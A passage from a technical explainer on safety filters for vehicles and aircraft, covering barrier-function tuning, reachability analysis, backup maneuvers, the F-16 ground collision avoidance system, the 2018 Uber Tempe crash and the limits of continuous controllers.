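The theory guarantees safety for a wide range of α but leaves the choice to the engineer, and the choice affects how the car drives. For the first-order condition and the half-degree drift:

| γ | Minimum time to the marking | Margin at which the drift must start to slow | Deceleration of the drift at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second | 10 s | 2.6 m, so the lane is too narrow to allow this drift at all | – |
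| 0.5 per second | 2 s | 0.52 m | 0.13 m/s² |
| 2 per second | 0.5 s | 0.13 m | 0.52 m/s² |
| 10 per second | 0.1 s | 0.03 m | 2.6 m/s² |

A small γ makes the car correct early and gently but rules out many harmless movements. If γ is large, the car can move freely until the last moment, when it must correct abruptly. With γ = 10, building up the required acceleration within one 0.1-second step produces a jerk of 26 m/s³. As γ grows, the condition approaches Nagumo's and has the same problem at the edge of the safe set.

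α does not have to be a straight line. Xiao and Belta simulated a car that started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another moving at 13.9 m/s, and had to stay at least 10 m away. They compared second-order barriers with three shapes of α.

| Shape of α | Distance beyond the 10 m minimum after 15 s | After 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, then square root | 0.019 m | less than 0.001 mm |
| Linear | 0.041 m | 0.4 mm |
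| Quadratic | 15.7 m | 13.0 m |

A quadratic α is very small near the edge, so the car keeps its distance. Far from the edge, α is large and leaves the controller more freedom. Xiao and Belta also scaled the functions differently, by factors of 2, 1 and 0.02, so the comparison reflects scale as well as shape. Scale matters a good deal, since with a factor of 1 instead of 2, the square-root version was so restrictive that the car could not reach its desired speed.

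Konda and colleagues determined exactly how loose α can be before the guarantee fails, for conditions of the form dh/dt ≥ −μ(h), where μ is any continuous function. The guarantee depends on the value of μ at zero and its behaviour just below zero. For example, it holds if μ(0) = 0 and μ is not positive for slightly negative margins. Well inside the safe set, μ can take any values and need not increase with h, so an engineer can choose the permitted speeds there for comfort or convenience, provided that μ is continuous and correct at the edge. The function √|h| fails because a margin obeying dh/dt = −√|h| could leave the set.

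In some cases no α works. An engineer might prefer the margin 0.85² − y² to 0.85 − |y| because it describes the same lane without a corner in the middle. Its second derivative is −2(dy/dt)² − 2y d²y/dt², and the second term, which contains the steering, is zero in the middle of the lane, where y = 0. With γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 2, a car that crosses the middle at more than 0.60 m/s therefore breaks the second-order condition however it steers, even though it has the full 0.85 m left. Changing α only changes the speed at which this happens. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) proves, for a similar case, that no pair of functions α₁ and α₂ gives a valid barrier.

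Ong and colleagues analyse a remedy that practitioners already use, letting the filter adjust α as it runs. The condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −ωα(h), and the quadratic program chooses the factor ω ≥ 0 together with the action, with a penalty for moving ω away from its preferred value. At the edge α(h) is zero, so no value of ω can weaken the condition there. Inside the set, the filter can briefly loosen the condition when the action has no effect on the margin. This version is necessary and sufficient for invariance even on unbounded sets, and it extends to higher-order barriers. However, the minimum time to the edge is no longer fixed, so a driver or engineer can't rely on always having 2 seconds.

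They also warn that barrier filters can jitter. If the effect of the action on h vanishes in some states, the filter divides by very small numbers near those states, and its output can change sharply with the state. The output may still be Lipschitz in theory, under continuous control, but it can chatter on a computer that acts in steps.

All of this assumes that the car can produce the acceleration the condition requires. With limited braking and steering, a function that looks like a barrier may not be one.

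### A barrier condition as a training reward

Researchers can also use the barrier condition to train a controller instead of filtering a finished one. In *Certificated Actor-Critic*, Xie and colleagues test this on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The cart must stay within 2.4 units of the middle of its track, and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. Each limit has its own margin function. At every step, the reward is highest if the discrete-time barrier condition holds and falls with the size of any violation. A second training stage teaches the cart to move to a target 2 units from the middle, fairly close to the edge, and rejects updates that would lower estimated safety.

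The researchers counted how many of 100 episodes lasted the full 500 steps without leaving the safe set.

| Length of the safety stage | Safe episodes after the safety stage | After 100,000 steps of the second stage | At the end (200,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| 30,000 steps | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The safety stage worked, and the second stage did not undo it. But the shorter and longer training runs used the same reward, so comparing them does not show how much of the safety came from the barrier condition. A hundred episodes without a failure are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

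The bigger difference from a filter is that the barrier condition here is only a reward. After 10,000 steps of training on the correct condition, the controller still left the safe set in 37 of 100 episodes. The invariance proof applies only if the condition holds at every step, which a reward cannot ensure.

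## Reachability: states from which harm can no longer be avoided

A barrier condition protects a car only if the car can take an action that satisfies it, and the limits of the brakes and tyres may rule out every such action. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s comes over a rise 50 m from a stopped truck, with no room to pass on either side. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 7 m/s², it needs 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 m to stop. It will hit the truck at 14 m/s or more, whatever the controller does. With full braking, the collision happens after 2.3 seconds. Until then the car is in its lane and touching nothing, so its margin is positive.

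### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some allowed sequence of actions avoids harm forever. Mathematicians call it the *viability kernel* of the safe set. If a state is inside the safe set but outside the recoverable set, harm has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. When the harm is a collision, roboticists call such a state an *inevitable collision state*.

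The recoverable set is also the largest part of the safe set that a controller can make forward invariant. It is usually smaller than the safe set. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that engineers take the safe set from the problem's requirements, and that in general no controller can make all of it forward invariant.

Whether harm can still be avoided from a given state depends on all the available actions. If the next lane were free, the car could still steer around the truck from 50 m away, even though it could not stop in time. With a truck 2.5 m wide, the car would have to move 2.2 m sideways, which takes 0.8 seconds and 24 m of road at a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s². It would move another 2.2 m sideways while stopping that motion, ending up 5 cm inside the far marking of the next lane.

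The two sets nearly coincide when motion is slow. A car can stop a sideways drift of speed w within a distance of w²/(2a), where a is its largest sideways acceleration. For the half-degree drift and a limit of 3 m/s², this distance is about 1 cm, so the car can still stay in its lane when it is almost at the marking. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car approaching a stopped truck needs tens of metres.

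### The best achievable margin

A single function describes the recoverable set. For each state x, let

V(x) = max over allowed actions of [ min over t ≥ 0 of h(x(t)) ].

For a given sequence of actions, the minimum is the smallest margin the car will ever have. V(x) is the largest value the controller can give this minimum. The controller can keep the car in the safe set if V(x) ≥ 0, but not if V(x) < 0. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) uses this definition over a finite time.

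For a car approaching a stopped truck at distance D with maximum deceleration A, the best action is full braking, so

V = D − v²/(2A).

At 50 m and 30 m/s, the margin h is 50 m, but V is about −14 m, which means the car would have needed about 14 m more road.

With other road users present, the problem becomes a game between two players. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes them as a controller that tries to keep the system away from the unsafe states and a *disturbance* that tries to push it into them. The disturbance may respond to the controller's action at every instant. A guarantee that holds against the worst behaviour also covers milder behaviour, including that of most drivers, who are not trying to cause a crash.

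For example, suppose the truck is moving at 29 m/s and may brake at 7 m/s² at any moment. If the car brakes equally hard at the same moment, it needs a gap of at least (30² − 29²)/(2 × 7) ≈ 4.2 m. This allows no reaction time and assumes the car can reach full deceleration instantly, which a jerk limit forbids.

### Stopping distance under a jerk limit

Suppose the car is travelling at speed v, without braking, when it has to stop. Its deceleration may increase at a rate of at most J, up to a maximum of A.

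Building up to full deceleration takes a time A/J. During this time the car loses A²/(2J) of its speed and covers a distance of

vA/J − A³/(6J²).

It then brakes at A from the remaining speed, which takes a further

(v − A²/(2J))²/(2A) = v²/(2A) − vA/(2J) + A³/(8J²).

Adding the two gives the stopping distance:

d = v²/(2A) + vA/(2J) − A³/(24J²).

The formula is valid if the car reaches full deceleration before it stops, which requires v ≥ A²/(2J). A slower car stops within a distance of (2/3)v√(2v/J). The formula's first term is the stopping distance without a jerk limit, and its second term is most of the extra distance that the limit adds.

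The table uses A = 7 m/s². The last column gives the gap the car needs when it is travelling at 30 m/s and the truck ahead is travelling at 29 m/s, if the truck can brake at 7 m/s² without a jerk limit.

| Jerk limit | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Stopping distance from 30 m/s | Gap needed behind the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 m | 64.3 m | 4.2 m |
| 20 m/s³ | 32.0 m | 69.5 m | 9.4 m |
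| 10 m/s³ | 35.4 m | 74.6 m | 14.6 m |
| 5 m/s³ | 42.0 m | 84.7 m | 24.6 m |
| 2 m/s³ | 60.0 m | 113.2 m | 53.1 m |

At 20 m/s, a jerk limit of 2 m/s³ more than doubles the stopping distance. With an obstacle 42 m ahead, a car limited to 5 m/s³ can just stop in time, while a car limited to 2 m/s³ hits it at about 14.7 m/s. The 2 m/s³ limit also makes the car 30 m behind the truck unrecoverable, although its position and speed are unchanged.

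(The formula lets the deceleration drop from A to zero at the moment the car stops, which passengers feel as a jolt. If the jerk limit applies there too, the stopping distance from 20 m/s at 5 m/s³ is 42.6 m.)

Tightening a smoothness limit can never enlarge the recoverable set. Every sequence of actions that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so the controller gains no new options and the best achievable margin V cannot rise. When harm can only be avoided by an abrupt action that the tighter limit rules out, V falls and the recoverable set shrinks.

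How much a jerk limit shrinks the set of states from which harm can still be avoided depends on the hazard. In the half-degree drift, a limit of 5 m/s³ raises the distance needed to stop the drift from 1 cm to about 6 cm, and a limit of 0.5 m/s³ raises it to about 18 cm. A centred car has 85 cm of room, so it can stop this drift even under the stricter limit. For braking from 30 m/s, however, a limit of 2 m/s³ adds 49 m to the stopping distance.

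A jerk limit also makes acceleration part of the state, because the car can no longer change it instantly. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and speeding up by 2 m/s² when the obstacle appears, with jerk limited to 2 m/s³, it takes one second to bring its acceleration down to zero. It needs 85 m to stop, compared with 60 m if it had been travelling at a constant 20 m/s.

### Computing V backwards

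Braking in a straight line can be solved by hand. For other systems, engineers compute V numerically with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which starts from the present margin and extends the prediction in small steps.

Let V(x, T) be the best achievable minimum margin over the next T seconds. For T = 0 it is simply h(x). If f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under action u, then a short step Δt further ahead

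V(x, T + Δt) ≈ min{ h(x), max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δt, T) }.

The computer tries each action, looks up the value of the state it leads to, and keeps the highest value. The result cannot exceed h(x), because it also accounts for the present margin.

For the car 50 m from the stopped truck, the values fall as the prediction lengthens:

| Seconds ahead | V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 m |
| 1 | 23.5 m |
| 2 | 4.0 m |
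| 3 | −8.5 m |
| 4.3 or more | −14.3 m |

A calculation that covers only two seconds would wrongly classify this state as recoverable. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that the set of states from which a system can stay safe for a limited time is generally larger than the set from which it can stay safe forever.

As Δt shrinks to zero, and with a disturbance d included, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

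0 = min{ h(x) − V, −∂V/∂T + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) }.

Either V equals the present margin, or it changes with T at the rate that the best action and the worst disturbance produce.

The calculation needs to check every moment up to T. Bansal and colleagues distinguish between the *backward reachable set* and the *backward reachable tube*. The set contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system to be unsafe at exactly the final time, and the tube contains those from which it can do so at any time up to then. A car that clips a pedestrian and drives on may be in an acceptable state at the end, so only the tube accounts for the collision.

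The standard method stores V on a grid covering all the states, so the memory and computation it needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, distance and speed need 10,000 grid points. Adding acceleration, as a jerk limit requires, raises that to a million. Six variables need a trillion points, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes each, and the computer has to update every point at each time step. In 2017, Bansal and colleagues called this exponential growth the method's main challenge, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives it as the reason classical methods are limited to systems with few variables.

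Engineers can split some systems into smaller parts and solve each one separately. Another approach, DeepReach, trains a neural network to approximate V, so there is no grid to store. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, and *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) refines it further. But if the network slightly overestimates V where V is near zero, it will label some lost states as recoverable.

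### V as a barrier function

If the gap D to the stopped truck is used as the barrier function, the barrier condition can require more braking than the car has. With γ = 0.5 per second, the condition limits the car's speed v to γD, so a car travelling at 30 m/s reaches the limit when the gap is 60 m. To stay within the limit, it would then have to slow down at γv = 15 m/s², about twice what its brakes can do, so the safety filter's quadratic program has no solution.

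A smaller γ fixes this. With γ = 7/30, or about 0.23 per second, the required deceleration never exceeds 7 m/s² for speeds up to 30 m/s. But a car travelling at 30 m/s must then start braking 129 m from the truck, twice its stopping distance.

V avoids this problem because it stays constant under full braking, so dV/dt = 0 and the barrier condition holds for any α. Choi and colleagues show that, without disturbances, this is true in general wherever V has a gradient. They also show that the set protected by any valid barrier function lies inside the recoverable set, so no barrier function can protect a larger set than V does.

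A controller that always takes the best action for V would be too cautious, because in many states it would never let the car get closer to the edge. A common remedy is to use the ordinary controller until V is almost zero and then switch to the best action. The car would drive at 30 m/s until it was 64 m from the truck and then brake at 7 m/s² at once. Choi and colleagues note that this switching often makes the motion jerky and is sensitive to numerical errors in the gradient of V.

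The barrier condition leads to gentler braking. A car that must satisfy dV/dt ≥ −0.5V begins braking 124 m from the truck. If it brakes only as much as the condition requires, its deceleration starts at zero and peaks at about 5.4 m/s².

Choi and colleagues build this allowance into the value function by multiplying the future margin h(x(t)) by e^(γt) before taking the minimum. The factor is always positive, so it does not change which states are recoverable, but it gives more weight to margins far in the future and lets the present margin shrink at a limited rate. The resulting filter always has an action within the system's limits, even against the worst disturbance. The function still has to be computed on a grid, so the method does not reduce the computation needed.

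### Checking a prepared escape

A car can use an action that is good enough instead of computing the best one. Engineers can prepare a *backup maneuver*, such as full braking, and check at every moment that it would still work. Each check simulates only one trajectory, so the amount of computation does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, give the check as a formula. Let φ(x, τ) be the state that the backup maneuver reaches τ seconds after starting from x. The engineer also chooses a *backup set*, a part of the safe set that the maneuver never leaves once inside, with its own margin h_b. For a braking car, this could be the states in which it stands still without touching anything. Then

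h*(x) = min{ h_b(φ(x, T)), min over 0 ≤ τ ≤ T of h(φ(x, τ)) }.

If h*(x) ≥ 0, the maneuver keeps the car in the safe set for T seconds and ends in the backup set. A car that starts the maneuver from such a state will pass the check at every later moment, because it follows the trajectory already checked until time T and stays in the backup set afterwards. The states that pass are therefore recoverable, although some recoverable states fail the check.

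The number of states that fail the check depends on the backup maneuver and on T, the time within which the car must stop. A car whose backup maneuver brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 150 m to stop from 30 m/s, so it would fail the check 100 m from an obstacle even though full braking would stop it in time. If T is 3 seconds, a car braking at 7 m/s² can lose at most 21 m/s, so it fails at any speed above 21 m/s, even on an empty road.

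A computer can check only a finite number of moments, and the car might leave the safe set between them. Rabiee and Hoagg describe a correction that requires h* to exceed the product of half the time between checks, the fastest rate at which the state can change, and the Lipschitz constant of h. For the car at 30 m/s with checks every 0.1 seconds, this adds about 1.5 m to the required distance.

For some systems, the simulation reduces to a formula. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, consider a maneuver that always slows the approach at a constant rate a_max. In the sign convention used here, the corrected margin is h − (dh/dt)²/(2a_max) when h is shrinking and h otherwise. For the car and the stopped truck, this margin equals V. Their application is a spacecraft that must avoid hitting an asteroid while observing it.

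*Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) applies the method to a car with the wheels on one side on dry road and those on the other side on ice. Braking as hard as possible on both sides turns the car and may spin it. Braking equally on both sides avoids this but lengthens the stopping distance. The paper's controller limits the car's rotation and sideways slip without forcing them to zero, so it can brake harder. The paper also gives a systematic way to find a backup set, starting from a region small enough that the backup controller never reaches the brakes' limits. The guarantee holds only if the driver's steering angle changes slowly, so it would not cover a sudden swerve on the icy road.

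Even with a good backup set, a fixed maneuver can be a poor way to reach it. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) replaces the fixed maneuver with a plan that the controller keeps improving while it runs. The plan must stay in the safe set and end in a backup set, but the controller may shorten the remaining time instead of always planning a full T seconds ahead. This freedom guarantees that the optimisation has a solution within the actuator limits. In 100 trials with a wheeled robot among dense obstacles, the method had no safety violations, and it reached the goal more often and with less computation than the three comparison methods. *SafeSpace* instead combines the safe sets of several backup maneuvers.

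### Barrier sets with limited actions

Accounting for limits on actions can greatly shrink the safe set. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) analyses a system that drifts away from the origin in each direction i at a rate η_i x_i, while the controller can push back at no more than ζ_i. The controller can make an ellipse with half-widths r_i invariant only if η_i r_i ≤ ζ_i in every direction.

Suppose the safe set is a circle of radius 1. In the paper's numerical example, the horizontal drift is weak (η = 0.4) and the control is strong (ζ = 1), so an ellipse in which the control can keep the system can span the circle's full width. Vertically, the drift is stronger (η = 1.4) and the control is weaker (ζ = 0.6), so the ellipse's half-height can be at most 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43. The largest such ellipse therefore covers about 43% of the circle's area.

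Limited control causes only part of this loss. For this system, the recoverable set is the part of the circle within 0.43 above or below the middle, edges included, which is about 53% of the circle's area. The remaining ten percentage points of the loss are recoverable states that the ellipse leaves out because of its shape.

The same two kinds of loss occur when a computer learns a barrier function from data. Liang and Lo (2022), in *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function*, note that many earlier learning methods ignored the limits on actions, which made almost any set look as if a controller could protect it. Their method samples states from the allowed set and looks for a barrier with flat faces that meets the barrier condition at every sample, using some action within the limits. They tested it on a jet engine model with 200 samples. The learned set leaves out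 allowed states that the controller cannot keep safe, and its flat faces may also cut off recoverable ones. Because the method checks the condition only at the samples, the condition can also fail between them.

Limits on how fast the action can change can make harm unavoidable from more states. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, treat the control signal as part of the state, so limits on it become barrier conditions like any other. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) does something similar with a learned barrier and limits both the range and the rate of change of each actuator. It proves that its optimisation always has a solution, even if the learned barrier is wrong. This guarantees that the commands stay within the actuator limits, but the robot avoids a collision only if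 the learned barrier is right and some allowed command can satisfy it.

### Flying into the ground

Fighter aircraft already carry a system that works much like a backup maneuver. It prevents *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a crew flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The flight can be entirely smooth, as when a disoriented pilot holds a steady descent toward a hillside, or it can begin violently, as when a hard turn drains blood from the pilot's brain and causes a blackout.

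Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. DefenceTalk, a defence news site, reports that 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004.

Terrain warning systems, which airliners also carry, sound an alarm and leave the recovery to the crew. The alarm has to sound early enough for a person to react, and it cannot help an unconscious pilot. The *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) can take over the controls. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that it predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g, and then returns control.

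Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet (1,340 m) while his instructor repeatedly told him over the radio to recover. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the system pulled the aircraft up.

The height needed for a pull-up depends heavily on how abrupt it is. At constant speed v and constant load factor n (the number of g the pilot feels), an aircraft diving at an angle θ loses a height of

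(v²/g) ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

before it is level. At 200 m/s in a 60-degree dive, this is about 480 m for a 5 g pull and 1,650 m for a 2 g pull, not counting the time needed to roll upright. Each second of delay costs another 173 m.

Shapiro reports that preventing crashes is the system's third requirement. The first is to do no harm, which includes staying within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot. The second is not to interfere. Pilots have to be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, so the system should act only when it must to prevent a ground collision. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, says the system starts the recovery at the last instant.

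The second requirement is hard to meet under a strict smoothness limit. In the example, if the system could pull only 2 g, it would have to take over at 1,650 m and would interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end safely. Because it can pull 5 g, it can wait until a crash is much more certain.

By autumn 2010, AFRL's tests had produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But test pilots fly planned manoeuvres over known terrain, so the record in service is better evidence.

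Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. A student who was unconscious four seconds from the ground almost certainly would not have recovered without the system, but some of the other pilots might have, so the counts are upper estimates of the lives saved.

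The system was fully functional in the early 1990s, according to Shapiro, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from them. The Air Force resumed the work because of his corrected analysis.

More air forces are adopting the automatic ground collision avoidance system. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to start fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel will fit it to its F-16s. Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation on Taiwanese F-16s after one crashed into the sea in January 2026. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that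 the two countries have been testing new flight software since July.

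## When smoothness limits prevent the safe action

Unlike the F-16's collision avoidance system, the software that drove an experimental car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 could not act abruptly. It detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had not allowed it to brake hard enough to prevent the collision, partly because of a limit meant to keep the ride smooth.

### The Tempe crash

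On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV owned by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) and driven by its software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software normally changed speed and direction gradually. It classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. In an emergency, it first withheld braking for one second, a delay ATG called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but she received no alert.

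If braking within the same two limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It never braked hard just to make an impact less severe, so it braked more gently when it couldn't prevent a collision within the limits than when it could.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
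| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | The software classified her as a bicycle, and then expected her to travel along the next lane |
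| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | The software classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around her, and began withholding braking |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The second of suppression ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
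| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The slight loss of speed had nothing to do with the woman. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

ATG told the investigators that it suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make an unnecessary extreme maneuver. NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, gives Uber's explanation as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Employees told Matousek and Bort (*Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*) that the unit had turned off emergency braking partly to impress Uber's chief executive on a planned demonstration ride. These sources were anonymous, but the reporters also saw internal documents.

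### What the limits cost

When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 m left. The table applies the stopping model from the reachability discussion to that moment. This idealised calculation ignores brake response time and the slight deceleration already under way.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 9.0 m/s² at once, which police tests found the car could achieve on that road | None: the car stops about 1.4 m short |
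| 7 m/s² at once | 8.0 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk capped at 20 m/s³ | 10.5 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk capped at 5 m/s³ | 15.6 m/s |
| 7 m/s² at once, but only after the one-second wait | 16.7 m/s |
| What happened | 17.4 m/s |

With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, the car's deceleration had reached only 6.1 m/s² at impact, so the cap on deceleration never took effect. Removing the jerk cap alone would have cut the energy of the impact by about three quarters. But the one-second wait would have eliminated almost all of that benefit, because the car had less than 4 m left by then.

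The first row should not be taken literally, because a brake delay of less than a tenth of a second would use up the 1.4 m. Still, a slower car can avoid a pedestrian without stopping. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for a person walking at 1.4 m/s to cover almost 0.6 m.

The SUV had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which ATG's software switched off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. She walked clear of the slower car in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s). The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-enacted the crash with a real car and a dummy pushing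 a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Dr Humphreys estimates that braking over the last 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph. The 24 mph figure is on the high side because it assumes the braking car would still have reached the pedestrian in 1.3 seconds. Braking would have delayed the impact and given the car more time to slow, so the same deceleration would have brought it down to about 17 mph.

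The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when the woman was about 74 m away and in plain view. NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds, or by about 2 seconds before impact. It also found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react. In the idealised model, full braking could start as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact, so NTSB's figure leaves some room for the brakes and the operator to respond slowly.

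Under ATG's two limits, the vehicle needed about 41 m to stop, so the software had to identify the danger earlier, about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point it still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

### Other causes, and what ATG changed

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the jerk limit. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of her driving time looking down. The board also blamed ATG's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

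The software had worse faults than its braking limits. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she had been walking steadily toward the car's lane. But imperfect perception was a reason to let the car brake hard as a last resort. The board accepted that pausing a planned maneuver can be reasonable in a system prone to false alarms. It criticised combining that pause with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

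After the crash, ATG removed the one-second wait, let the software brake hard to soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. ATG reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph in a city.

The safe action at Tempe had to be abrupt only because the software recognised the danger so late. With better perception, the jerk limit would have been almost irrelevant. ATG simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which correctly identified the woman from 88 m away and predicted that she would cross. From that distance, a car at 20 m/s can stop with about 2.4 m/s² of braking, even with jerk capped at 5 m/s³.

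### Passing left or right

A jerk limit of 20 m/s³ would have been much less harmful at Tempe than one of 5 m/s³. But for some tasks no Lipschitz limit is loose enough, because the safe action has to change discontinuously with the state.

The car is approaching a stopped truck at 30 m/s. The truck is 2.5 m wide and in the middle of the car's lane, and the lanes on both sides are free. To get past, the car must be at least 2.2 m to the left or right of the lane's middle when it reaches the truck. Let Y(y₀) be its offset from the middle at that moment if it starts at an offset of y₀. If both the controller and the car's dynamics are Lipschitz, nearby starting points lead to nearby arrival points, so Y is continuous.

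Suppose the controller passes on the left when the car starts 0.5 m left of the middle, and on the right when it starts 0.5 m right. Between these two starting points, Y changes from at least 2.2 m to the left to at least 2.2 m to the right. A continuous function takes every value in between, so for some starting point Y = 0 and the car drives into the middle of the truck.

A tighter Lipschitz limit makes the problem worse. Take a controller whose steering depends on offset and distance to the truck, and changes by at most L degrees per metre of offset. Two cars that start parallel to the lane and a distance Δ apart can then be no further apart after t seconds than

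Δ cosh(√(5.6L) t),

where 5.6 m/s² is the lateral acceleration per degree of steering at this speed. The last car to pass on the left and the first to pass on the right must end up 4.4 m apart, which sets a minimum distance between their starting points. Every start between them ends in a collision. If the truck is 100 m away, this strip is at least 3.3 cm wide for L = 0.5 degrees per metre. For L = 0.1 it is at least 72 cm wide, more than two fifths of the offsets at which the car is inside its lane.

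In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lv and colleagues (2024) call the necessary jump a bifurcation and demonstrate the failure in simulation. They trained two controllers, one continuous and one able to jump, to drive a car past an obstacle and return to a straight path. From random starting points, both respected the safety constraint and earned the same high reward. They then started the car 1 cm to the left, exactly in the middle, and 1 cm to the right. The controller that could jump steered to one side each time, while the continuous one blended the left and right maneuvers and violated the constraint.

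The starting positions that led to failure spanned less than a centimetre, and Zou and colleagues think this is why earlier studies missed the problem. A test with random starting positions will rarely sample such a narrow strip. A smoothness limit would make the fault easier to find only because it would widen the strip, causing more starting positions to fail.

They also tested a warehouse robot moving at 0.3 m/s toward a square obstacle. With the continuous controller, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. With the other controller, the robot avoided the obstacle from every start they tried. This demonstration doesn't give a failure rate, but the result is what we would expect from the argument.

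A continuous controller can still avoid hitting the truck in two ways. It can pass on the left from every starting position, but this means a longer detour for a car that starts on the right, and it fails if the left lane is occupied. It can also stop in front of the truck, but Zou and colleagues exclude this by requiring the car to reach a target area within a fixed time from every start.

Their stronger theorem rules out the first option as well, but it also assumes that the possible starting points include a loop around the obstacle, as when robots start on all sides of a pillar, and that all of them must reach a single target area that contains no obstacle. Imagine the loop as a rubber band. If the controller is continuous, the band moves and stretches but never tears, and by the deadline it lies inside the target area, where it can shrink to a point. It would then have come off the pillar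 without crossing it, which is impossible. So no continuous controller can bring every robot to the target safely.

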